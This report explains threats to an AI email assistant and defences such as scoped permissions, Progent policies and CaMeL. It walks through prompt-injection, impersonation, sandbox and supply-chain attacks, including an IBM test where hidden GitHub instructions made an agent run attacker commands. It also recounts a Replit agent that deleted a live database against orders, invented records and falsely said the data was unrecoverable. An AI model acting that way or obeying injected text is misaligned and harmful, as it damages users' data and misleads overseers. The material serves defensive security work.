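2. In March it used a compromised build setup for Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security, to steal the token that LiteLLM's maintainers used to publish new versions.
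3. With that token it uploaded two versions containing a backdoor to PyPI, the main public library of Python packages.
4. The backdoor was available for three hours, during which there were nearly 47,000 downloads.

A company could have installed the backdoor without choosing LiteLLM, or knowing that its agent used it, because another package depended on it. The download count measures exposure, and the number of organisations affected could be far smaller because automated systems often download the same package many times. One of the few signs of later harm is weak evidence from Claw Times, an unattributed site, which reports that OWASP's list of incidents for early 2026 includes a breach at the company Mercor linked to LiteLLM.

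### Impersonation of the owner

An attacker can exploit an agent's willingness to obey its owner by impersonating the owner. The attacker learns who the owner is, finds a channel where the agent does not check identity, and makes a request the owner could plausibly have made. In *Agents of Chaos*, an attacker took over an agent just by copying the owner's display name and messaging the agent in a new private channel.

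An attacker may not need to pose as the owner. Simon Willison gives an invented example in which a stranger tells Willison's assistant that Willison wants his password-reset emails forwarded to a new address and then deleted. Checking the sender's identity would stop this only if the assistant also refused to take the owner's instructions second-hand.

### Flaws in the harness

The harness has the same kinds of bugs as other software. Suppose the office assistant can open links, and a stranger sends it a link to a machine inside the company's network. The model requests the page as it would any other, and a faulty harness fetches it without checking the address. This puts internal data into the model's input, even though nobody outside the network could have reached that machine directly. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery.

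Zhang and colleagues collected 446 published security advisories about the source code of OpenClaw, the harness in *Agents of Chaos*. They sorted the flaws into five classes: hostile text entering the prompt or memory, unsafe execution of tools, weak isolation, unsafe network requests and logs, and missing checks on who is calling. Many of these flaws can defeat a safeguard that works on its own. For example, a permission check can't stop an add-on's setup code if the harness runs that code before the check. All parts of such a harness run with the same privileges, so a fault in one can spread to the others.

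They then wrote a tool, ClawAudit, with rules for two standard code scanners. On 217 advisories they had not used to write these rules, the scanners' existing rules found 21.7% and 13.8% of the flaws, while the new rules found 66.8% and 75.1%. A supplier's statement that it scans its code is therefore weak evidence that the harness is sound. The new rules also raise so many false alarms on live code that people must sort through the results by hand.

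Help Net Security describes two flaws in mechanisms meant to contain coding agents. In Cursor, an attacker who altered the agent's environment could make pre-approved commands carry out other actions, so automatic approval made the attack easier. In OpenAI's Codex, the agent's own output could change the boundary of its sandbox.

### Exhausted resources

An attacker can make an agent useless or expensive without getting it to disobey anyone. In an April 2026 study of web pages, Google found a page that tried to lure AI readers to a second page, which streamed text without end. An agent that followed the link would keep reading until it hit a limit. Whoever made the page may only have wanted to keep AI systems away from the site, but an attacker could use the same page against an agent.

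Email can have a similar effect. If a 50,000-token attachment stays in the input for ten passes through the loop, the model processes 500,000 tokens. Some providers charge less for repeated text, but it still adds to the cost. This route is easy to leave off a threat list. Zhang and colleagues, for example, left general resource exhaustion out of their classes because it cannot be observed by auditing source code.

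### An agent that exceeds its authority

An agent may also do serious damage when nobody is attacking it. In 2025 a coding assistant from Replit deleted a business's live database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. It invented thousands of records and falsely reported that nobody could restore the data. Help Net Security relays the case from OWASP, which argues that safety and security teams can't treat such failures separately, because an attacker would exploit the same permissions.

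The agent had valid access to the database, and the prohibition existed only as text in its input. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions someone has authorised. The threat model should therefore not count an instruction such as "do not delete anything" as a barrier to deletion.

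### Two quick screens

A full threat model takes time, but two short rules can show whether an agent belongs to a dangerous class. The first is Willison's "lethal trifecta". An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A tool from GitHub, a site where programmers store code, combined all three. It could read private code, read public bug reports, which anyone can write, and publish proposed changes, through which an attacker could leak the private code. Willison advises users to avoid the combination because they cannot rely on any filter to catch every attack.

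The second comes from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

A session here means a run that starts with fresh input. An agent that needs all three properties should not operate autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision by a person or some other reliable form of checking.

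Meta describes an email agent much like the office assistant. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A, or work without sensitive data, which removes B. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C. The third option is usually the practical choice for a company that answers the public, because the first would stop the agent from reading the public's mail and the second would remove the lookups that make its replies useful.

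The rules differ mainly in the last property. Willison's rule covers only ways for data to leave, so it does not cover attacks that delete records or change a price. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledges this gap and welcomes Meta's addition of changing state. But he objects to Meta's original diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe", because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any system that matters, so an agent without it could change only things that don't matter, for example inside a sandbox. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

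Ayzenberg's answer is consistent, but the result depends on how the deployer interprets B. A team that takes B to mean "confidential data" could let an agent read strangers' mail and delete calendar entries, and still believe it had followed the rule. The table compares the two rules on five arrangements, using Ayzenberg's intended meaning of B.

| Arrangement | Lethal trifecta? | More than two of Meta's properties? |
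|---|---|---|
| Reads strangers' mail, looks up records and sends replies without approval | Yes | Yes |
| Reads strangers' mail and can delete records, but cannot send anything out | No | Yes |
| Reads strangers' mail and records, cannot send, but saves notes for later runs | No | Depends on whether the notes count as state |
| Reads only trusted mail, looks up records, and sends through an altered email tool | No | No |
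| Works on a live database with no outside text, and deletes it by mistake | No | No |

The third arrangement is the hardest to judge. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a practitioner's commentary, asks whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state. If it doesn't, a stranger's text could enter the agent's notes in a session without C and take effect in a later session that has B and C but reads only trusted mail. Each session would satisfy the rule, but the attack as a whole would use all three properties. A deployer should therefore count saved notes as a change of state, or treat them as untrustworthy input when the agent reads them back.

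Meta says that its rule does not protect against mistakes or excessive privileges, and that the rule can fail if users confirm warnings blindly. An agent that has all three properties needs more protection, but one that passes either screen still needs the longer procedure.

### OWASP's list as a check for gaps

People tend to list the threats they have already heard about, and a published list can help them find others. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is now widely used. The right-hand column applies it to the office assistant.

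| OWASP category | Office-assistant example |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | A hostile email gives it a new task |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | It uses the sending tool to mail every customer |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Somebody uses its leaked credential to search all records |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The email tool copies messages to an attacker |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | An attachment leads it to run a command, if it has a tool for that |
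| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Its notes contain a stranger's instructions |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | It accepts a forged message from a supplier's agent |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | Its wrong reply triggers an automatic order elsewhere |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | Its confident explanation persuades staff to approve a harmful email |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | It acts against its instructions with no attacker |

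Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe these as risks that early adopters have already experienced, but in their announcement they name an incident for only six of the ten. They describe categories 3, 7, 8 and 9 in general terms instead. No category is named for resource exhaustion, so the list can only supplement the procedure.

### How common attacks are

Google's study provides the most direct count of prompt injection attempts. Software searched Common Crawl, a public archive that stores two to three billion web pages a month, for typical phrases such as "ignore" followed by "instructions". Most matches were articles about prompt injection, so Gemini then judged the intent of each passage and people reviewed the results.

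Google found pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, and instructions meant to keep AI readers away. A small number of pages contained instructions for stealing data, and others contained instructions for an agent to delete the user's files. These malicious examples were crude, and many appeared to be experiments by individual site owners. Google saw little use of the more advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025. But detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

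Google's account does not give the starting number, so that rise could mean a few dozen more pages or many thousands. A three-month comparison is also weak evidence of a trend, though Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication. The search could miss attacks with unusual wording, and the archive excludes most social media and all private email. Email is the most important route for attacks on the office assistant.

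Google's study counted web pages and contains no evidence that any of them hijacked an agent. A page does harm only if an agent reads it and follows its instructions. AI News (2026) nevertheless claimed in its report on the study that public web pages are "actively hijacking" companies' agents.

According to Help Net Security, OWASP's 2026 report, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, cites registered software flaws, suppliers' warnings and breach reports for nearly every category of risk, whereas the 2025 edition described plausible threats. OWASP links prompt injection to six of its ten categories. It also counts security advisories, with the workflow platform n8n first at 57 and Claude Code second at 22.

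Those counts come from GitHub data on 53 agent projects, collected in April 2026, according to VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*. An advisory records a disclosed flaw, whether or not an attacker ever used it. A project may also have many advisories because many people examine it. OpenClaw is not among the top five, although Zhang and colleagues collected 446 advisories for it, so the ranking evidently depends on which projects a survey includes and how it counts advisories.

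The clearest cases of actual damage came from altered software, when postmark-mcp passed messages to an attacker, and from error, when Replit's assistant deleted a live database. For prompt injection, these sources mostly report demonstrations and attempts. Successful attacks may be rare, or victims may not notice them because a hijacked agent's records look ordinary. A deployer can't tell which from the published counts. On this evidence, it would be reasonable to rank the altered email tool higher among the threats to the office assistant, but not to rank the stranger's email lower, because that attack is very easy to try and only the model's judgement can stop it.

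## Giving the agent an identity and limiting its permissions

In most rows of the office assistant's threat table, only the model's judgement prevents a stranger's email from compromising the customer records. Permissions can add a barrier that doesn't depend on how the model interprets the email. To set them, the deployer must be able to distinguish the agent from the people it works for, and must decide what the agent may do both in general and in each task.

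### Borrowed logins and shared accounts

Giving an assistant a staff member's login is the quickest way to connect it to an inbox, but the assistant can then do everything she can do, and the logs record its actions under her name. If a customer's record leaks, nobody can tell from the logs whether she or the assistant sent it, and the company can't lock the assistant out without locking her out too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned against sharing logins in an August post, Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026). According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese report on the post, NIST also sees legal and privacy problems when nobody can establish who made a payment or shared a medical record.

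The usual alternative is a service account, a login that belongs to a program. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how these accounts go wrong when developers create long-lived credentials, embed them in configuration files and attach permanent permissions that nobody reviews afterwards. A service account also gives everyone who uses the agent the same access, so a trainee who isn't allowed to see payment details can get them by asking the agent, if the agent's account has access to them.

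### Delegating authority to an agent

A better arrangement separates the agent's identity from its permissions. The agent gets its own identity, which proves only that a request comes from this program. A named person then gives it part of their authority for a task. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, call this a grant and note that the organisation's policy still limits it. The credential that carries the grant should expire soon after the task ends.

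Suppose Maria in customer support asks the assistant to answer a customer's question about a replacement part. The steps below combine mechanisms from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* and *AI Identity* (2026).

1. Maria signs in as herself and gives the assistant the task.
2. The machine that runs the assistant proves to the company's identity service which program it is running. It receives an identity document that is valid for a few minutes.
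3. The assistant asks the identity service for permission to look up one customer and send one reply on Maria's behalf. The service sends a prompt to Maria's phone, and she approves it there. A hostile email might influence what the assistant asks for, but it can't approve the request.
4. The identity service issues a token, a signed digital pass. It names Maria, the assistant, the task, the two tools and an expiry time.
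5. The model requests the lookup. The harness passes the request to a vault, a separate program that holds the database credentials. The vault either makes the call itself or returns a credential that works for that call only. The model never sees a password, so no email can talk it into revealing one.
6. The database service checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for this database, and that Maria herself may see this customer. It returns the record and logs both names.
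7. The reply goes out in the same way, and the token expires.

No single credential does all of this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that the document in step 2 identifies the running program but not the user it works for. Maria's sign-in identifies her but doesn't authorise any particular action. The token in step 4 typically follows OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. But OAuth permissions, called scopes, are often too coarse for tool calls. For example, a scope may allow sending mail without restricting the recipients.

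Step 3 also needs a person to approve requests. An assistant that answers a shared inbox overnight has nobody to ask, and if Maria got two hundred prompts a day, she would soon approve them without reading them. The manager who owns the assistant could instead give it standing permission to handle routine mail and renew that permission every few weeks. The permission should be narrow enough that the manager would accept any action it allows without reviewing it.

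Anyone who steals a token can use it until it expires, unless the issuer has tied it to a secret key that only the agent's software holds. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens. Expiry and revocation may also fail to stop work already under way. Zhou and Zhang note that a second agent may keep working after the first has changed its plan, and that a queued message may go out after somebody has withdrawn approval for it. The mail system should check permission again before sending a queued message.

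This establishes who acted and for whom, but the assistant can still be a confused deputy. If a hostile email gets the model to request the wrong customer's record in step 5, the way the deployer wrote the permission determines whether the request succeeds.

### Permission by role, by attributes and by task

| Basis | Example rule | A hostile email prompts a search for other customers | Main weakness |
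|---|---|---|---|
| Role | The support assistant may look up customers and send email | Allowed | Takes no account of why the agent is asking |
| Attributes of the request | It may look up a customer whose address matches the sender of the message, during working hours | Refused | Depends on choosing the right attributes and getting them from a reliable source |
| Task | For message 4471, it may look up r.osei@example.com and reply to that address | Refused | Every task needs its own policy |

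Role-based permissions work for people because people use judgement about when to use their access. Maria's role lets her open any customer's record, and her manager trusts her to open only the ones she needs. When an agent takes over the role, anyone who can get text into its input can influence which records it opens, and the role lets it open any of them. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. An agent needs the tool for sending email when its task is to send Alice an update, but not when its task is to summarise unread mail, and an attacker could then use the tool to steal data. A role that covers both tasks has to allow the tool during both.

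Attributes help only if the attacker can't set them. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between information that may inform a decision and the authority to make it. For example, a customer's address can be established from a company directory, but not from a sentence in an email asking for the reply to go elsewhere. The harness should therefore use ordinary code to take the sender's address from the message header, rather than get it from a model that has already read the message.

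The permissions a task needs also depend on how the agent carries it out. The assistant could answer a shipping question by reading the full customer record, or by using a tool that returns only the delivery date. The deployer can offer that tool and leave access to the full record out of the policy.

### Checking every tool call

Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, sits between the agent and its tools and checks each call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions on its arguments. Here is a policy for one message to the office assistant, in a simplified version of Progent's notation:

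```
forbid send_email      when attachments.length > 0
allow  read_message    when id == 4471
allow  lookup_customer when email == "r.osei@example.com"
allow  send_email      when to == "r.osei@example.com"
                        and cc.length == 0 and bcc.length == 0
```

For each call, Progent selects the rules for that tool and checks the "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules. The first rule whose conditions are met decides the outcome. If no rule's conditions are met, Progent blocks the call, a policy known as default-deny.

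Suppose the model calls the sending tool to email r.osei@example.com a two-line message with a delivery date. Two rules cover this tool. The "forbid" rule doesn't apply because the message has no attachment, and the "allow" rule's conditions are met, so the email goes out.

Now suppose the message contains hidden instructions to send every customer's details to records@collector.example. The model requests a lookup with a wildcard in place of the address. The only lookup rule requires one exact address, so Progent blocks the call. If the model then tries to email the collector, the "forbid" rule again doesn't apply, but the recipient doesn't satisfy the "allow" rule, so Progent blocks that call too. Progent returns an error message that restates the user's task, so the assistant can still answer the original question. The wording of the attack doesn't affect the check, because no model takes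 part in it.

The policy would also stop the assistant from opening a password-reset email, since it lets the assistant read only message 4471. But it doesn't restrict what the reply says. If the assistant had handled another customer earlier in the same run, that customer's record would still be in the model's input and could end up in the reply. Each message should therefore have its own run.

In Progent, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before it has seen any outside text. It then proposes changes as results come in. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares each proposal with the current policy. If A(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

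A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*)

In words, an update may remove permissions freely, but adding any requires approval. In the AgentDojo tests, 6% of updates needed it.

This scheme works better for a request like Maria's than for a shared inbox. The instruction "Answer new mail" doesn't specify a customer, so every lookup and reply would count as an added permission. A deployer could avoid this by using a template and having ordinary code fill in the message number and the sender's address before the model reads the body. If somebody forges the sender's address, the reply goes to the real customer.

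A company can do this without a research prototype by using Cedar or Open Policy Agent, general-purpose policy engines that take a description of a request and return a decision. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend both for default-deny checks on tool calls, although AWS created Cedar and so has an interest in its use. Any such engine can check only the calls that pass through it.

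### How well Progent works

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on ASB, another benchmark for attacks on agents. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) later independently tested Progent with an attack designed for it, in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. The table shows attack success rates.

| Test | Agent's model | Without Progent | With Progent |
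|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Shi and colleagues, ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| Narisetty and colleagues, part of AgentDojo, fixed attack | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% | 4.2% |
| Narisetty and colleagues, part of AgentDojo, adaptive attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Not reported | 2.6% |

In their main results, Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approved every added permission. The initial policy, without later changes, reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. The rate was zero when a person reviewed each addition, but Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer knew what to refuse. On ASB, most remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

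Narisetty and colleagues used one template for their adaptive attack, which presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, in the hope that the model updating the policy would allow it. This attack did worse than the fixed one, perhaps because its milder wording was also less persuasive to the agent. The low figure may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Narisetty and colleagues did not try an automated search like that of Nasr and colleagues, or an attack that uses only permitted calls.

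The test is narrow in other ways. It used a small model and covered eight user tasks in each of three simulated environments. In the environment with email and calendars, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so the result comes from the other two, banking and the workplace chat service Slack. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that develops agent-security tools, and their paper has not been peer-reviewed. Even so, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) call this the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor in *guardscope*. Shi and colleagues had tried three adaptive attacks of their own, which raised the success rate only slightly.

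The two teams also got different results for task completion. Shi and colleagues found that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. In the independent test, the share of tasks completed under the fixed attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1% with Progent, and each task needed about fifteen times as many model calls. The same small model wrote the policies in that test, and it may have written them badly. A fixed template would avoid the extra calls.

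Progent can't prevent harm that the policy permits, such as a false delivery date in a permitted reply. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantees are only as good as the rules, which people can easily get wrong. It also warns that hostile text in a tool's result may lead to looser rules. The solver detects this, but a person or a fixed setting still has to refuse the change.

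### Filtering records before the model sees them

A rule on arguments limits what the agent can request but not what data it receives. A lookup of a customer's delivery date might also return her payment history and private staff notes. SANS and AWS guidance published in September 2026, covered in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, recommends filtering when the agent retrieves data. The query should run with the rights of the person the agent is acting for, so that the model never receives anything this person couldn't open in the normal application.

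Many deployers instead put an instruction in the system prompt, the standing text at the start of the model's input, such as "do not show payment details to trainees". The details are still in the input, and only the model's judgement keeps them out of the answer. In *Agents of Chaos*, a filter based on the requester's rights would have kept the email with the Social Security number out of Jarvis's input.

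For the office assistant, the deployer also has to decide whose access rights to apply. Maria may see every customer's record, so if the filter used only her rights, a stranger's email could lead the assistant to retrieve any of them. The deployer can also apply the customer's own rights, so that the filter returns only what that customer would see when logged in to the company's website. This is a workable version of the rule that privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text. The assistant can still do the lookups that make it useful, and it is less likely to send one customer another's record by mistake, which nothing in the earlier table could stop.

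A filter that relies on existing access rights repeats any mistakes in them. If every employee can open the payroll folder because nobody restricted it, an agent acting for any of them can open it too, and can read the whole folder in seconds. The agent's saved notes need the same filter. Otherwise, a record it fetched for one employee and saved to memory would be available the next day when it works for a trainee who isn't allowed to see that record.

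### Learning rules from behaviour

People have to write all these rules, and for some tools they can't list every acceptable value. Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuardian*, give the example of a travel assistant, whose policy would have to name every possible destination. Their system learns rules from what the agent does during a trial period:

1. It records each tool call, with its arguments, the time and the amount of text involved.
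2. It groups similar calls and turns each group into a general pattern, such as text files in a certain folder between certain hours.
3. It records which tools followed which, and treats any other order as a violation.
4. Once the agent is in use, it checks every call against the patterns and the permitted order.

AgentGuardian was tested on a research assistant and an IT support agent. For each agent, it learned from 60 harmless requests and was then tested on 40 more, plus ten designed to break the rules. It caught 18 of the 20 rule-breaking requests, but with so few attempts, the true share it misses could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. None of the 20 was an adaptive attack. AgentGuardian also wrongly rejected 8 of the 80 harmless test requests. At that rate, it would block 20 messages a day in an inbox that receives 200 harmless ones. In six other harmless cases, it caught the agent's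 own errors, such as inventing a file name.

Learned rules can be much looser than they look. With ten examples, the rule for the file-writing tool accepted any text, and it became usefully strict only with all 60. Abaev and colleagues also print a rule that they say limits the agent to reading text files in two folders. But the pattern has a third alternative that matches any path without a space, so it would accept a text file from any folder.

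A more basic objection is that a trial period shows what the agent did, which may differ from what it needed to do. If the office assistant downloads the whole customer table whenever it needs one address, the learned rule will permit that. Abaev and colleagues assume that nobody misuses the agent during the trial. They suggest leaving out rare inputs or having IT staff review them, but this wouldn't catch excess access that the agent uses every day. Learned rules are therefore better as a first draft. The office assistant has only three tools, so its deployer can write the rules by hand. A company with hundreds of tools could start by writing rules for those that send, pay or delete, and use learned drafts for the rest.

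### Where standards stand

NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). In the same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to apply existing identity standards to agents. On 27 October, NIST set out ten principles in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

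Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the principles. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try. These are design principles, not a standard for certifying products. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten, and it plans demonstrations and a practice guide.

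If Maria's assistant passes work to a supplier's agent, the supplier needs to know that the request came from Maria, through the assistant, and what limits apply. *AI Identity* reports that no standard format exists for recording such a chain, and that this is holding back adoption by companies. Little research addresses the question. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review from July, places only two papers under identity and delegation. Twelve vendors have formed the Blueprint Alliance, based on a design by the identity company Okta, and plan to test their products together using existing open standards, as THE Journal's *New Industry Alliance to Work Toward Common Security Model for AI Agents* (2026) reports.

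The Model Context Protocol (MCP) adopted OAuth 2.1 in 2025 for connections between agents and tool servers, giving both sides a standard way to establish who is connecting and what broad permissions they have. Zhou and Zhang describe the protocol's OAuth scopes as coarse, and contrast them with systems that tie authority to a specific operation. A product can follow the protocol's authorisation rules without limiting the records and recipients in each call, so a deployer buying an MCP product should ask which component sets those limits.

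## Limiting the damage a misled agent can do

Even with narrow permissions, the office assistant reads strangers' mail, opens customer records and sends replies. A deployer should assume that some email will eventually fool the model, and ask what a fooled model could do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a design rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger an action with harmful consequences. Some designs come close to this by fixing the agent's actions before it reads anything from outside. Where that is impractical, isolation can limit the damage, and a person can check the riskiest actions.

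### CaMeL, step by step

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) describes one such design, Google DeepMind's CaMeL. CaMeL divides the agent's work between two language models and an interpreter (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., *CaMeLoT*, 2026). The privileged model writes a plan without ever seeing outside text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

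Suppose Maria asks the assistant to answer the customer's question in message 4471. The privileged model, which has seen only her request and the tool descriptions, writes a short program (simplified here):

```
message  = read_message(4471)
question = quarantined("What does the customer ask?", message.body)
record   = lookup_customer(message.sender)
reply    = quarantined("Answer from this record.", question, record)
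send_email(to = message.sender, body = reply)
```

1. The interpreter fetches the message and attaches labels to it. Labels state where a value came from and who may read it.
2. The quarantined model reads the body and returns the customer's question. The interpreter stores the answer with the body's labels. If the body contains hidden instructions, the quarantined model may follow them, but all it can do is return misleading text.
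3. The interpreter looks up the record for the address in the message header. The record's label lists its permitted readers, who are the company's staff and that customer.
4. The quarantined model drafts the reply. The draft inherits the labels of both the question and the record, because it may contain parts of either.
5. Before sending, the interpreter passes the call, its arguments and their labels to a policy, a piece of ordinary code that allows or refuses the call. The policy here requires the recipient to be a permitted reader of everything in the draft. The customer is one, so the email goes out.

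A hostile email can't add a search for other customers, because the program contains no such search and the privileged model never reads the email. It can still change the values the program uses. Suppose Maria had asked the assistant to reply to whatever address the customer gives in her message. The quarantined model would then supply the recipient, and an attacker could make it return records@collector.example. The sequence of calls would still match the plan, but the policy would block the email because the collector isn't allowed to read the record.

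This protection depends on the policy checking the right argument. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example of a policy that requires a message's subject and body to be trusted but accepts a recipient address taken from untrusted text. That is fine for a message anyone may read, but it would let an attacker redirect a message containing a customer's record.

CaMeL doesn't check whether a reply is true, so a hostile email could still produce a false delivery date. Outside text can also affect which of the plan's existing branches runs. If the program offers a refund whenever the customer reports a broken part, a stranger can get the refund by reporting one. CaMeL also applies its policy to one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that a plan with a forbidden last step will therefore run all the earlier steps before the interpreter stops it. Their extension checks the whole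 program before it starts.

The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave each of three agents its own copy of CaMeL and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The coordinating agent included the summary, which contained the planted instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the outside email to its plan. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data separately, with an interpreter that rejects any instruction containing a tool's output.

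They also measured how CaMeL affects the performance of current models. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, it reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so the researchers had to add a description of the output format to every tool. They ran CaMeL without policies, so the figures reflect only the effect of fixing the plan in advance. A strict policy would probably block some more tasks. Shumailov is an author of both papers.

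### Simpler designs

CaMeL is the most elaborate of the six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. The table applies three simpler ones to the office assistant.

| Pattern | In the office assistant | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model matches each email to one of twenty prepared replies, and ordinary code sends it | No action outside the list | An email triggers the wrong prepared reply | Questions nobody anticipated go unanswered |
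| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads the message | No added tool calls | An email changes what the assistant looks up or writes | Tasks fail if the next step depends on what the message says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each attachment and answers only "invoice" or "not an invoice", and ordinary code forwards the invoices | One file cannot affect how the assistant treats the others | A hostile file passes as an invoice | It suits only tasks that divide into separate items with short, fixed answers |

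Plan-then-execute is the most flexible of the three but offers the weakest protection. It has no labels, so a hostile email could lead the assistant to search for extra confidential material during a lookup it had already planned. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that the assistant could then hide this material in its reply as invisible characters. Action-selector is much safer, and a company whose mail is mostly a few common questions may lose little by using it.

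These drawbacks have been argued rather than measured. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness by following a fixed plan, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on incoming mail. That is plausible for questions about delivery dates, but less so for a supplier's email with instructions to download a form, fill it in and upload it to a portal.

### How much useful work the defences block

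*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, February 2026) is a benchmark made up entirely of tasks like the supplier's form. It combines 60 tasks in online shopping, managing code on GitHub and daily life with planted instructions to make 560 attack cases. The tasks take about seven steps on average, and each requires the agent to change its plan as it goes and follow a legitimate instruction from outside, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. By the paper's count, only 6 of the 97 tasks in the older AgentDojo benchmark require any replanning, so a defence can score well there just by holding the agent to its first plan.

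They tested ten defences. The table gives results for nine of them with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | What it does | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 52% | 57% | 20.6% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 52% | 49% | 23.9% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 58% | 53% | 16.9% |
| PromptGuard2 | Detects attacks and discards the whole tool result | 58% | 17% | 14.5% |
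| PIGuard | Detects attacks | 12% | 2% | 1.8% |
| ProtectAI | Detects attacks | 2% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Tool Filter | Chooses the permitted tools at the start | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan and tracks data | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | Checks each call against rules that can change | 25% | 16% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan and checks proposed changes to it | 37% | 33% | 1.1% |

Every defence that kept attack success below 2% also blocked a large share of legitimate work. DRIFT blocked the least, but still completed about 30% fewer tasks than the undefended agent when there was no attack. The two detectors with low attack success did badly because they couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones.

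CaMeL's score of zero follows almost directly from the choice of tasks. A plan the agent fixes before reading can't include a step it learns about only by reading, and all 60 tasks have such a step. On AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks with comparable task performance, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Together with the figures from Peters-Gill and colleagues, this suggests that the loss in task performance depends mainly on how predictable the work is. A deployer can estimate the loss by counting how many of a hundred recent emails the assistant could have answered with a plan made in advance.

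AgentDyn is a better test of usefulness than of security. Li and colleagues used one standard attack wording and call their attacks relatively weak against the newest models. They favour the tenth defence, Meta's SecAlign model, which completed 55% of tasks with a 9.0% attack success rate, but Nasr and colleagues broke it 96% of the time with adaptive attacks. Li and colleagues also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation. A real deployment could ask a person to approve unplanned steps, which would let the agent complete some of the tasks it otherwise fails.

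### What missing isolation allows

An agent that has to change its plans as it reads needs to run in a restricted environment. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research showed what can happen without such restrictions when they carried out authorised attacks on two proprietary agent products in 2025 (*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, 2026).

One product was an assistant that read bug reports on GitHub and proposed fixes. The testers filed a report with instructions inside a link that had no visible text, so a person viewing the page saw only blank space. When a project owner asked the assistant to look at the report, it ran the testers' commands in a container, which is supposed to separate a program from the rest of the machine. The container could connect to any address on the internet, so the testers connected it to their own server and took control. From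 there they could reach cloud storage with copies of other projects' code.

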